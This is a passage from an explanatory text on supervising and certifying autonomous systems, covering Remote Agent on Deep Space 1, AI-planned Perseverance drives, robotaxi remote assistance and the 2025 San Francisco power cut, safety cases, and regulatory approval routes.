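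| Vehicle | Delay there and back | Remote driving | Remote assistance | Goal-setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | About 0.5 seconds | At low speed | Yes, if it can wait safely | Yes |
| Moon rover | About 2.6 seconds | Very slowly | Yes, if it can wait safely | Yes |
| Mars rover | About 25 minutes on average | No | Only for questions that can wait that long | Yes |

### How the ground team supervised Remote Agent

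The ground team supervised Remote Agent mainly through goals, which it could edit by radio. It could also give the software less freedom by sending a finished plan or a conventional command sequence. The project had planned a 12-hour run to build confidence before the two-day experiment, but skipped it after a spacecraft fault on 6 May 1999 delayed the project by about a week. Bernard and colleagues take the decision to skip the run as strong evidence that the project trusted the software. Lack of time may also have contributed, since only one week remained for the experiment.

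The spacecraft team was least comfortable with the planner, so the Remote Agent team ran an identical twin of it on Earth. The twin used live telemetry, and a testbed with the real flight software supplied its navigation data and predicted turn times. Operators could use it to estimate how the planner on board would perform. They also had several displays:

| Display | What operators saw | Limitation |
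|---|---|---|
| PacketView | Each message from Remote Agent as a line of coloured text, with gaps marked | Operators had to work out the overall situation themselves |
| ExecView | Planned activities on timelines, coloured as future, running, complete or overdue | It drew wrong conclusions when messages were missing |
| PS Graph | The depth of the planner's search, plotted against the number of steps | It showed that the planner was struggling, but not why |
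| Stanley | A diagram of the hardware, coloured by condition, with fault alerts | It did not show continuous values such as battery charge |

ExecView's weakness came from the design of the telemetry. Most messages reported only what had changed, so operators needed the earlier ones to interpret them. If a "task finished" message was lost, a display could keep showing the task as running. Sending the complete state at regular intervals would have limited such errors but required transmitting more data.

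PS Graph exposed the first anomaly on 17 May. When each step of a search extends the plan, the graph is a straight diagonal line. When the planner abandons part of a plan and goes back, the line leaves the diagonal. The graph showed much more of this backtracking in flight than in the previous day's ground test, which had shown the team what a normal line looked like. The difference puzzled the team until it found that the two planners had worked from different lists of asteroids.

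Operators noticed the stalled executive the next morning because Remote Agent had not ended the engine's thrust as expected. They had a file of predicted events, which the team had made so that the right specialists would be at their desks. The executive still accepted low-level commands, so the team could investigate the deadlock before stopping the experiment.

Either ground staff or the spacecraft's conventional fault protection could send the single command that disabled Remote Agent. The team set Remote Agent's fault thresholds slightly lower than fault protection's so that it could respond first. If it did not resolve a fault quickly enough, fault protection would shut it down and take over. This automatic shutdown mattered because the spacecraft could not communicate with Earth while it photographed asteroids.

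On 21 May, Remote Agent misjudged the engine's state because of the lost sensor message. The Stanley display relied on a ground copy of the diagnosis software, which reconstructed the hardware's state from a small set of values sent by the spacecraft. Such a display can repeat an error made on board, so operators also need raw measurements that bypass the autonomous software.

### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

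Human planners have set routes for Mars rovers for 28 years. They study the terrain, mark waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the plan to the rover. Perseverance can steer round obstacles between waypoints by itself. JPL had Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, choose the waypoints for the rover's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. The model ran on Earth, so the rover had no more autonomy than before.

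In JPL's account, the model analysed images from an orbiting spacecraft and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

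JPL's summary says the model created the route "without the input of human route planners", but this refers only to the initial route. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL engineers then reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the rover's drivers divided the route more finely than the model had, because ground-level images that the model had not received showed the ripples more clearly. JPL's account differs on this point, saying that the model used the same imagery as human planners.

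The correction shows why reviewers need information that the planner lacks. With only the orbital images, they might have approved the original waypoints. A digital twin might not have revealed the problem either, because it can test a drive only on the terrain that engineers give it. The review also had to happen before the drive, because the rover would have travelled about 65 metres between sending a picture and receiving a reply. Signals between Earth and Mars took about 20 minutes each way that month, and on 10 December the rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours.

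Two successful drives are very little evidence of reliability. A method that failed 78% of the time would still succeed twice in a row in 5% of attempts. Anthropic, which sells the model, also reports the engineers' forecast that it will halve route-planning time, but the saving depends on how long a careful review takes. Research on vigilance suggests that reviewers may become less attentive if most routes need no changes.

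### How many systems can one person supervise?

A simple estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can operate acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then spends on it. While one vehicle runs alone, the person can attend to others. The number of others that fit is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and the first vehicle adds one:

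vehicles per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a shuttle runs for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60 shuttles. A fleet of 120 would need two people.

The interaction time must include finding out what is happening. If that takes another minute, the answer falls from 60 to about 30. Neglect time is harder to measure because it ends when the shuttle needs help, which may be before it asks for any. A shuttle that misreads a closed road as open could drive on for several minutes without asking for help.

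The formula also assumes that requests arrive evenly spaced. In practice, if 120 shuttles each request help once an hour, the assistants receive two requests a minute on average, but none in some minutes and five in others. Two assistants could handle the average only by working without a pause, so they would have no spare time to clear a queue.

Queueing theory gives the probability that a request has to wait. Let *a* be the average workload, which is requests per minute multiplied by minutes per request, and let *c* be the number of assistants. If requests arrive randomly and independently, and service times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), the formula is:

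*W* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*)

probability of waiting = *W* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *W*)

If two requests arrive each minute and each takes one minute to handle, *a* is 2. With three assistants, *W* is (8/6) × 3 = 4, and the probability is 4 / (1 + 2 + 2 + 4), or 44%.

| Assistants | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
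|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 60 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 20 seconds |

A team that wants quick answers therefore has to pay assistants to be idle more than half the time. Larger teams need much less idle time because random peaks in requests from many vehicles partly cancel out. With 70 assistants and 60 one-minute requests a minute, each assistant is busy 86% of the time, yet only about one request in seven has to wait, and those wait six seconds on average. But a 17% rise in requests would use up all of this team's capacity, whereas the team of five could handle more than double its usual load.

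Aviation rules start from a much stricter limit. Under section 107.35 of the US rules for small drones, one person may not pilot more than one aircraft at a time, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which would rely more on automation. A fixed limit is easy to enforce but doesn't account for how often an aircraft needs help. Operators can provide evidence of this when they apply for a waiver.

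### What robotaxi companies disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises the answers, and the companies' letters add details:

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way network delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
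| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from a 2 mph tool used only in training |
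| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Waymo states in its letter that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of its assistants are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. Assistants answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a common pool. They do not watch vehicles continuously.

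None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles request help, but Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the help it provides. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock supply 705,600 minutes of work a week, and the company reports more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend at most 1.8 minutes on the average trip. That is still enough time for ten requests of ten seconds each, so the staffing figures are not enough to determine how independent the cars are. Waymo adds that its software resolves most requests before anyone answers, so a simple count of requests would overstate its dependence on people.

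Markey's office argues that every millisecond can matter and criticises the longer delay to the Philippines. It cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. For a car waiting at an obstruction, an extra 100 ms is unimportant compared with the time an assistant needs to understand the scene. The companies said much less in their answers about the longest time a vehicle might wait for a person.

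Delay matters more when a vehicle acts before remote staff can respond. Waymo says that a collision alert should reach its staff in about 100 ms, but that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation. After the Cruise collision, remote staff connected too late to stop the car from pulling over with a woman underneath it. Waymo's design is therefore safe only if its software can determine that nobody is trapped.

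All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. His office doubts this because, in a case the NTSB investigated, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A vehicle can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is much harder to check an assistant's answer to a question that the vehicle's own software could not resolve with confidence. Validation should therefore include wrong answers from assistants, as it does false sensor readings.

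The industry carefully distinguishes between assisting a robotaxi and driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the real question is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. Calling assistants "drivers" blurs a useful technical difference, because a delayed steering command is more dangerous than a delayed suggestion. But as the school bus case shows, he is right that the car and the assistant need to be tested together.

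### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to a third of San Francisco. The outage severely tested Waymo's remote assistance because it affected many cars at once.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and slow responses added to congestion. At a later hearing, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said that the cars coped at first, but requests rose as more cars met dark signals in the evening.

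The queueing formula assumes that cars' requests are independent, but here a power cut led many cars to send the same request. The cut also disabled mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it could have interfered with the replies as well. Stanford CIS describes stopped robotaxis blocking one another, so some might have needed to move before others could.

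Such a queue can grow quickly in the shuttle fleet. On an ordinary day, each of the 120 shuttles asks for help once per hour of driving, and with five assistants on duty only 6% of requests have to wait. Suppose a power cut makes each shuttle ask after every ten minutes of driving instead. Together, the assistants can answer five requests a minute, which is as many as 50 moving shuttles generate, so the fleet settles with about 50 shuttles moving and 70 stopped, each for about 14 minutes at a time.

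The overload also affected emergency services. One of the city's dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls in total. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

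Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars' caution also contributed, because each unnecessary request delayed help for a vehicle that needed it. The cars crossed 7,000 signals, so they could often manage alone, but that count doesn't measure how long the others blocked the road.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that Waymo has since changed its software to tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals need not contact an assistant. This prevents the queue from forming, which hiring a few more assistants would not do. However, the message has to reach cars when phone networks may be down, and Waymo needs evidence that the cars can cross safely without the confirmation they used to request.

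Zoox says it reduces the number of robotaxis in service when its assistants are too busy. That limits new demand but does not help cars that are already stuck. The shuttle's team could also make the availability of assistants part of the operating domain. If the expected wait exceeded 30 seconds, for example, shuttles at a stop would stay there, and those on the road would finish their current leg. Emergency services would need a separate line with its own staff. The team should test these arrangements by having every shuttle in a simulation request help during the same ten minutes, with real assistants answering and part of the phone network switched off.

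## Building the safety case and obtaining approval

The shuttle's developers now have proofs and results from simulations, track tests and trials with supervisors. Someone has to decide whether this evidence justifies carrying passengers, but separate reports don't show how one result depends on another. A safety case sets out the reasoning so that other people can check it. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), manufacturers of driver-assistance systems only had to collect the documents that standards require. That is no longer enough for automated vehicles, whose makers may have to defend their reasoning in a liability case.

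### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes slow the shuttle by at least 5 m/s²". Evidence is a result that supports the claim, such as a record of brake tests. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim. Assumptions are statements the team relies on without proving them, and counter-evidence is anything that gives reason to doubt the claim.

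Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels that link an assumption in the diagram to a monitor in the working system. If the monitor detects that the assumption is false, the team has to reopen the claim.

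A small part of the shuttle's safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Throughout its operating domain, the shuttle stops before it hits a pedestrian standing in its path | Claims 1 to 3 |
| Claim 1 | The sensors detect the pedestrian at 20 m | Track trials with dummies |
| Claim 2 | The software commands braking within 0.5 seconds | A model-checking proof, and timing tests on the shuttle's computer |
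| Claim 3 | The brakes slow the shuttle by at least 5 m/s² | 60 stops on a test track |
| Assumption | The pedestrian stands still | None |

The argument is the stopping-distance calculation, which leaves the shuttle 5 m to spare at 10 m/s.

A reviewer then reads the test log and finds that all 60 stops took place on dry asphalt. The operating domain allows up to 4 mm of rain per hour, so the evidence supports claim 3 for only part of the domain, and the main claim doesn't follow. More dry stops would not fill this gap. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the shuttle needs 25 m to stop and hits the pedestrian.

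The team could limit the main claim to dry roads. That claim would be accurate, but the safety case would not cover driving in rain, which the shuttle is allowed to do. The team could instead remove rain from the operating domain. The rain sensor alone would then be inadequate, because roads stay wet after the rain stops, so the shuttle would also have to stay parked for some time after each shower. The team could also test the brakes on a wet track. If they achieve a deceleration of only 2.5 m/s², the team can keep rain in the domain but has to limit the shuttle to about 8.8 m/s on wet roads.

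The reviewer could also question the evidence. The testers may have used an empty shuttle with new brake pads, and a full one with worn pads may need more room to stop. Or the reviewer could challenge the assumption, because a child who runs out 8 m ahead is moving. At 10 m/s the shuttle would hit the child even on a dry road. Beside the parked cars near the hospital, where a child is most likely to run out, the limit is 5.5 m/s and the shuttle can stop in 5.8 m. The team therefore needs a separate claim for that stretch, with its own evidence.

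All these claims concern the vehicle. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) adds arguments about the process that produced the vehicle, its compliance with standards and laws, the context, and the soundness of the argument itself. Each test result was correct, so the dry-road gap is a flaw in the argument's soundness.

### How Waymo decides on a release

A braking test gives a distance, a model checker gives a proof, and a hazard analysis gives a list, so a team can't simply add them up. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, handles this. Before each release, the company reviews twelve criteria, which fall roughly into four groups:

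| Group | Criteria | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering work | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation | Completed hazard analyses, and requirements that have passed their tests |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance, collision risk, impeded progress, traffic rules | Simulated conflicts compared with an attentive human driver, and predicted collisions per million miles |
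| Severe harm | Vulnerable road users, high-severity situations | Analysis of incidents near pedestrians and cyclists, and the rate at which new dangerous scenarios turn up |
| Open problems | Conservative severity estimates, risk management, field safety | Software bugs rated by the worst plausible outcome, and overdue safety issues |

Impeded progress covers cars that stop or slow down improperly or get stranded. Because it is one of the criteria, a release can't score well overall just by making cars drive too cautiously.

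At Waymo, an expert responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. The board also approves the target for each criterion before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result. Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results into one number, and no criterion formally outranks the others. One failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked deployments.

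The board also decides how to release the software. It can prohibit driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, limit the total distance driven, or allow more driving in cities where the company has more confidence. A distance limit is useful even when the risk estimate is poor. If the team can show only that the shuttle's serious failure rate is below three per million kilometres, a limit of 10,000 km keeps the expected number of serious failures below 0.03.

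Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, so outsiders can see that Waymo compares predicted collisions with a human benchmark, but not how large a margin it requires. And because experts weigh the results together, two careful boards could reach different decisions from the same twelve reports.

### Aurora's hundreds of claims

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, starts its safety case with the claim that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". It divides this into five claims: that the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, safe when something fails, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company keeps improving and is trustworthy. Aurora divides these further, and the safety case for trucks that customers own and run with nobody at the wheel has about 550 claims. Each claim is assigned to a team that must produce the evidence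 for it. An audit may be better evidence than a driving test for some claims, such as the claim that the company monitors safety by measuring and analysing safety indicators.

This structure makes it clear who has to prove what. But even if each of hundreds of claims is well supported, they may not all be true. If each of 550 claims independently had a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 58%. This is why a reviewer should first look for the claims whose failure would do the most harm. The calculation isn't an estimate of Aurora's risk, because real claims are not independent and not every false claim would make a truck dangerous.

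Waymo's safety case, by contrast, explains and tests the company's method for judging releases, and Waymo applies that method to each new version in its release review. Aurora's approach makes it easier to trace a particular doubt to the relevant evidence, while Waymo's suits a company that releases software often.

Neither approach determines how much evidence is enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, concludes that deciding this is the most fundamental difficulty in assuring automated driving. The participants reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria.

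### How safe is safe enough?

Being safer than a human driver seems the simplest criterion. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a version called positive risk balance, which requires the system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers at every level of severity. A shuttle that halved minor injuries but caused more deaths would fail. The framework excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent, so the comparison is fair only if the human benchmark excludes them too.

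An average can also hide a risk that falls on a few people. Suppose the shuttle injures half as many pedestrians as a human driver would, but rarely recognises people in wheelchairs. It could pass the comparison and still seriously endanger patients arriving at the hospital. The criterion "absence of unreasonable risk", which Waymo uses, would allow a reviewer to reject the shuttle. But this criterion has no numerical threshold, so people have to agree on what is unreasonable.

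British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call a risk that meets this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A developer has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose adding a sensor to each of ten shuttles costs £50,000 in total and would prevent an expected 0.05 deaths over the shuttles' lifetime. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000 and the developer has to fit the sensors, even if the shuttles are already safer than a human driver. If the sensors cost £2 million instead, that would be 20 times the benefit, and the developer could probably refuse.

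ALARP therefore keeps developers under pressure to improve safety even after they beat a fixed benchmark. But on its own, it could permit a dangerous vehicle whose faults are very expensive to fix, so British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them. The shuttle's team could sensibly combine the three criteria by requiring a lower injury rate than human drivers, no severe risk concentrated on one group, and every further safety measure that is worth its cost.

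The new United Nations rules on automated driving use a "competent and careful" human driver for comparison. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because it excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who make the average worse. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept and lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept. No approach is presumed to be better than another. Manufacturers can therefore choose a method that suits their evidence, but they may compare their vehicles with different drivers.

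### Approval on the road

Approval routes differ most in whether anyone outside the company can stop a vehicle before it goes into service:

| Route | What the developer submits | Who checks it | What they can refuse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A safety case | Independent assessors | A finding that the safety case conforms | Voluntary standard, third edition 2023 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A safety case and evidence of a safety management system | A national type-approval authority | Approval to sell the model | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
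| China's GB 44721—2026 | Evidence that the model meets the standard | Chinese vehicle regulators | Admission to the market | Issued in August 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 |
| US federal rules | No safety case, only the company's own certification to existing vehicle standards | NHTSA, after sale | Continued use without a recall | Guidance on automated driving under revision |

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise collision, led the drafting of its first edition in 2020. Its long lists of topics that a safety case should address help a team notice what it has left out. The standard sets no minimum score or number of test miles. An assessor could fault the shuttle's safety case for ignoring wet roads, but has no legal power to keep the shuttle off the street.

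#### The UN regulation

Under type approval, an authority examines a model before sale, and the manufacturer may then sell any number of copies. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries applying a UN Regulation recognise one another's approvals. The new regulation is paired with a Global Technical Regulation for countries such as the United States and China. This second text is a non-binding template until a country writes it into its own law.

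The UN's vehicle forum adopted both texts in June 2026, but the binding one is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, an official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. Until then, developers can apply for approval under existing rules such as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles in the EU.

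Earlier vehicle rules relied more on fixed tests. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a UN regulation on lane keeping that sets a minimum following distance, which a tester can measure and pass or fail. A general requirement to drive safely needs an argument as well as measurements. The new regulation relies more on the safety case, the manufacturer's management system and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible. The authority can audit the range of scenarios a manufacturer considered, so it would have a good chance of noticing that the shuttle's team had never tested braking on a wet road.

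The text still has gaps. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a British paper of September 2026 found requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and assessments with no matching requirement. Two authorities could fill such gaps differently, yet each would have to accept the other's approvals. Japan has raised a separate concern that when a single neural network does the whole driving task, an authority may be unable to find out why the system made a decision, or to reproduce a failure after an accident.

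#### China and the United States

GB 44721—2026 is a mandatory national standard for automated driving. 肖 reports that legislators are also considering a change to traffic law that would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations committed while the system is driving. In the same interview, Sifakis said checking compliance with rules may slow Chinese companies down but will be an advantage in the long run.

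In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards. No federal standard tests how well an automated system drives. In 2025 NHTSA announced plans to amend several standards that assume a human driver, including those on windscreen wipers. Such changes make it easier to sell a vehicle without a steering wheel, but they aren't evidence that it can drive. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. The consultation opened on 31 July 2026 and is due to run for a year.

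States fill part of the gap, and *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) compares four of them. Washington, Georgia and North Carolina rely on self-certification, while Arizona asks companies to submit documents. None of the four sets its own operating domain. In such a state, the dry-road gap might become known only after the shuttle had hit someone. California, by contrast, requires permits, and used that power to suspend Cruise.

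The American system lets companies start sooner, and Waymo's record shows that a good developer can reach a high standard under it. But the system gives much less protection against a developer whose safety case is weak or doesn't exist.

### Why aviation rules do not fit neural networks

Aircraft developers normally follow the DO-178C standard for their software. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. They also trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes functions that no requirement calls for. Finally, they measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

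Code coverage checks reveal little about how a neural network behaves. The program that runs one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks mostly multiplies and adds, and a few inputs could exercise every line. The network's behaviour comes from about 13,300 trained parameters, and nobody can identify which ones implement a rule such as "turn left if an aircraft approaches from the right".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, which applies to data much of the requirements tracing used for conventional software. For a network that finds runways in camera images, developers would specify which runways, weather and light the data must include, and show that it does. They would test the trained network on images it has never seen, then check that it performs equally well on the aircraft's computer. These checks can reveal that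 the data lacks a condition, such as snow, but they can't trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code, as a conventional code review can.

EASA published a concept paper on this approach in 2024 for systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 it proposed more formal guidance for consultation. Grosvenor and colleagues also cite EASA guidance from 2026, but class the aviation regulators' publications as concept papers and roadmaps. They describe the joint standard from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE as still in development. Until it is finished and regulators accept it, applicants will have to agree with the authority on how to demonstrate safety in each project.

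### NASA's reviews

A NASA science mission must pass a series of reviews, from its requirements and design to its readiness for launch, but no outside regulator certifies its software. Experts from outside the project assess the work, and a senior official decides whether the project may continue. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program also analyses the software of the agency's most critical missions. The program has its own management and budget, so a project manager who is short of time can't cancel its work.

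NASA's reviewers examine one spacecraft for one flight, whereas a type-approval authority judges a design that a company may copy thousands of times. NASA's process therefore allows very specific decisions. For example, the Deep Space 1 project rejected an untested patch for Remote Agent but approved a new six-hour scenario that ran without the patch. The drawback is that the reviewers and the official who makes the decision all answer to the agency that wants to fly the mission.

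### Do safety cases improve decisions?

There is little evidence that safety cases work. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA hazard analysis method, found that most publications gave opinions or instructions for writing safety cases, not data on their effectiveness. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill later examined seven claimed benefits in a 2017 report for NASA, using more than 50 publications and interviews with about a dozen practitioners. Such sources show what experienced people believe, but those people rarely see what would have happened without a safety case. A better test would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about systems with known flaws, provide a structured argument to only one group, and count how many flaws each group found.

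The best-known safety case failure involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. About 40% of the hazards in it were still open and another 30% were unclassified. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

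Leveson argues that confirmation bias makes such failures likely. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and give too little weight to evidence against it. In the shuttle's braking tests, a mild example, an engineer who wants to show that the brakes work has 60 good results and no reason to test them in the rain. Leveson's remedy is to have analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe.

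In eliminative argumentation, a method described by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), a team lists the reasons to doubt each claim in the safety case and gains confidence only by ruling them out. For example, 60 test stops on dry roads would leave the doubt about wet roads visibly unresolved. The method still depends on someone thinking of each doubt, and counting resolved doubts can mislead, because one serious doubt may matter more than fifty trivial ones.

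Another remedy is to separate the author from the people whose work the safety case defends. At Waymo, safety specialists who did not develop or run the release methods write the case. The owners of those methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting a team assess itself, but everyone involved works for the company. Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave criticised it for failing to do its job properly.

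The search for dangers must not lead reviewers to presume that a system is safe until someone proves otherwise. After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003, some engineers feared serious damage and asked for images of the wing. The accident investigators found that the engineers had been required to prove that the situation was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. Reviewers of an autonomous system should therefore need only a credible reason for doubt, such as a test log with no wet days, to delay a release until the developers have answered it.

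## Keeping the evidence valid after release

The evidence in a safety case describes the shuttle as it was when the team tested it. After approval, the team will update the software, replace worn parts and perhaps extend the route. Any of these changes can undermine a result that was correct when someone recorded it, and so can changes that nobody at the company made:

| What changes | Example | Evidence in doubt |
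|---|---|---|
| Software | A new program predicts where cyclists will go | Simulations and track tests of driving decisions |
| Training data | Engineers retrain the pedestrian detector with more night-time pictures | Every detection result, including those for daylight |
| Hardware | The supplier changes the brake pads | The braking rate, and every stopping distance calculated from it |
| Operating domain | The route gains a street with a tram line | The hazard analysis and the simulated traffic |
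| Surrounding traffic | Electric scooters become common | Assumptions about how fast other road users approach |
| Operator practice | Each remote assistant looks after more shuttles | Measured waiting times and error rates |

Retraining affects many results because it can adjust all of a network's parameters at once. For example, better detection at night may come with worse detection by day. Changes in traffic are easy to miss because they happen without a software release to prompt a review. The team has to look for them, for example by counting scooters along the route every few months.

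### From a change to a list of tests

Suppose the developers replace the software that predicts how people and vehicles will move. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose following recorded links from the changed part to the claims that depend on it, and sorting those claims into valid, invalid and uncertain:

| Claim | Status | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the shuttle by at least 5 m/s² on a dry road | Valid | Keeps the existing brake tests |
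| The software commands braking within 0.5 seconds | Uncertain, because the new program may need more processor time | Repeats the timing tests |
| The shuttle stays stopped until its path is clear | Uncertain, because the decision to move off uses predictions | Repeats the closed-loop tests |
| Predicted positions of cyclists are accurate to 1 m | Invalid, because the measurements came from the old program | Measures the new program's errors |

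The team then chooses regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. It should run every test linked to an invalid or uncertain claim, starting with the claims whose failure would do the most harm. It should also run a test for each past incident and a random sample of the tests for claims it marked as valid. If a test in that sample fails, somebody forgot to record a link, and the team has to rerun far more tests.

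A survey cited by Abeywickrama and colleagues found that this work is still mostly manual, costly and prone to error. It also found that such analyses tend to mark too many claims as affected, which tempts a team with a deadline to shorten the list by guesswork.

If the tests pass, the team can release the update in stages, first to one shuttle with an attendant, then to a few without, then to the whole fleet. Before each stage, the team writes down which results would halt the release. It also needs a way to roll back to the previous version, and should practise doing so. However, the previous version may no longer suit the route. If a tram line has opened on the route since that version was released, rolling back could remove the software that handles trams, and the team would have to park the shuttles instead.

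### Remote Agent's change board

Until the end of 1998, the Remote Agent team tested its software to find and fix bugs. From January 1999, four months before the flight, it no longer fixed every bug it found. Senior team members formed a change control board, which examined each proposed fix down to the lines of code involved and then voted on it. Closer to the flight, the Deep Space 1 project set up a second board.

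Bernard and colleagues report that the team's board received 66 requests and rejected 18, including eight of the last 20 and six of the last 10. These figures imply the following pattern:

| Requests | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First 46 | 10 | 22% |
| Next 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Last 10 | 6 | 60% |

The numbers fit a sudden increase near the end better than the steady one Bernard and colleagues describe. The board had no time for full retesting, so it could either approve a fix with little evidence that the modified software worked as a whole, or keep the spacecraft away from the conditions that triggered the bug.

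Such a restriction can be safer than a repair, even though it leaves a known fault in place. Suppose a planner fails whenever a turn takes more than an hour, and the team can choose asteroids that need only shorter turns. The restriction removes nearly all the risk from this bug. A repair would do the same, but if one late repair in 50 introduces a serious new fault, the team takes on that added risk without knowing which conditions to avoid.

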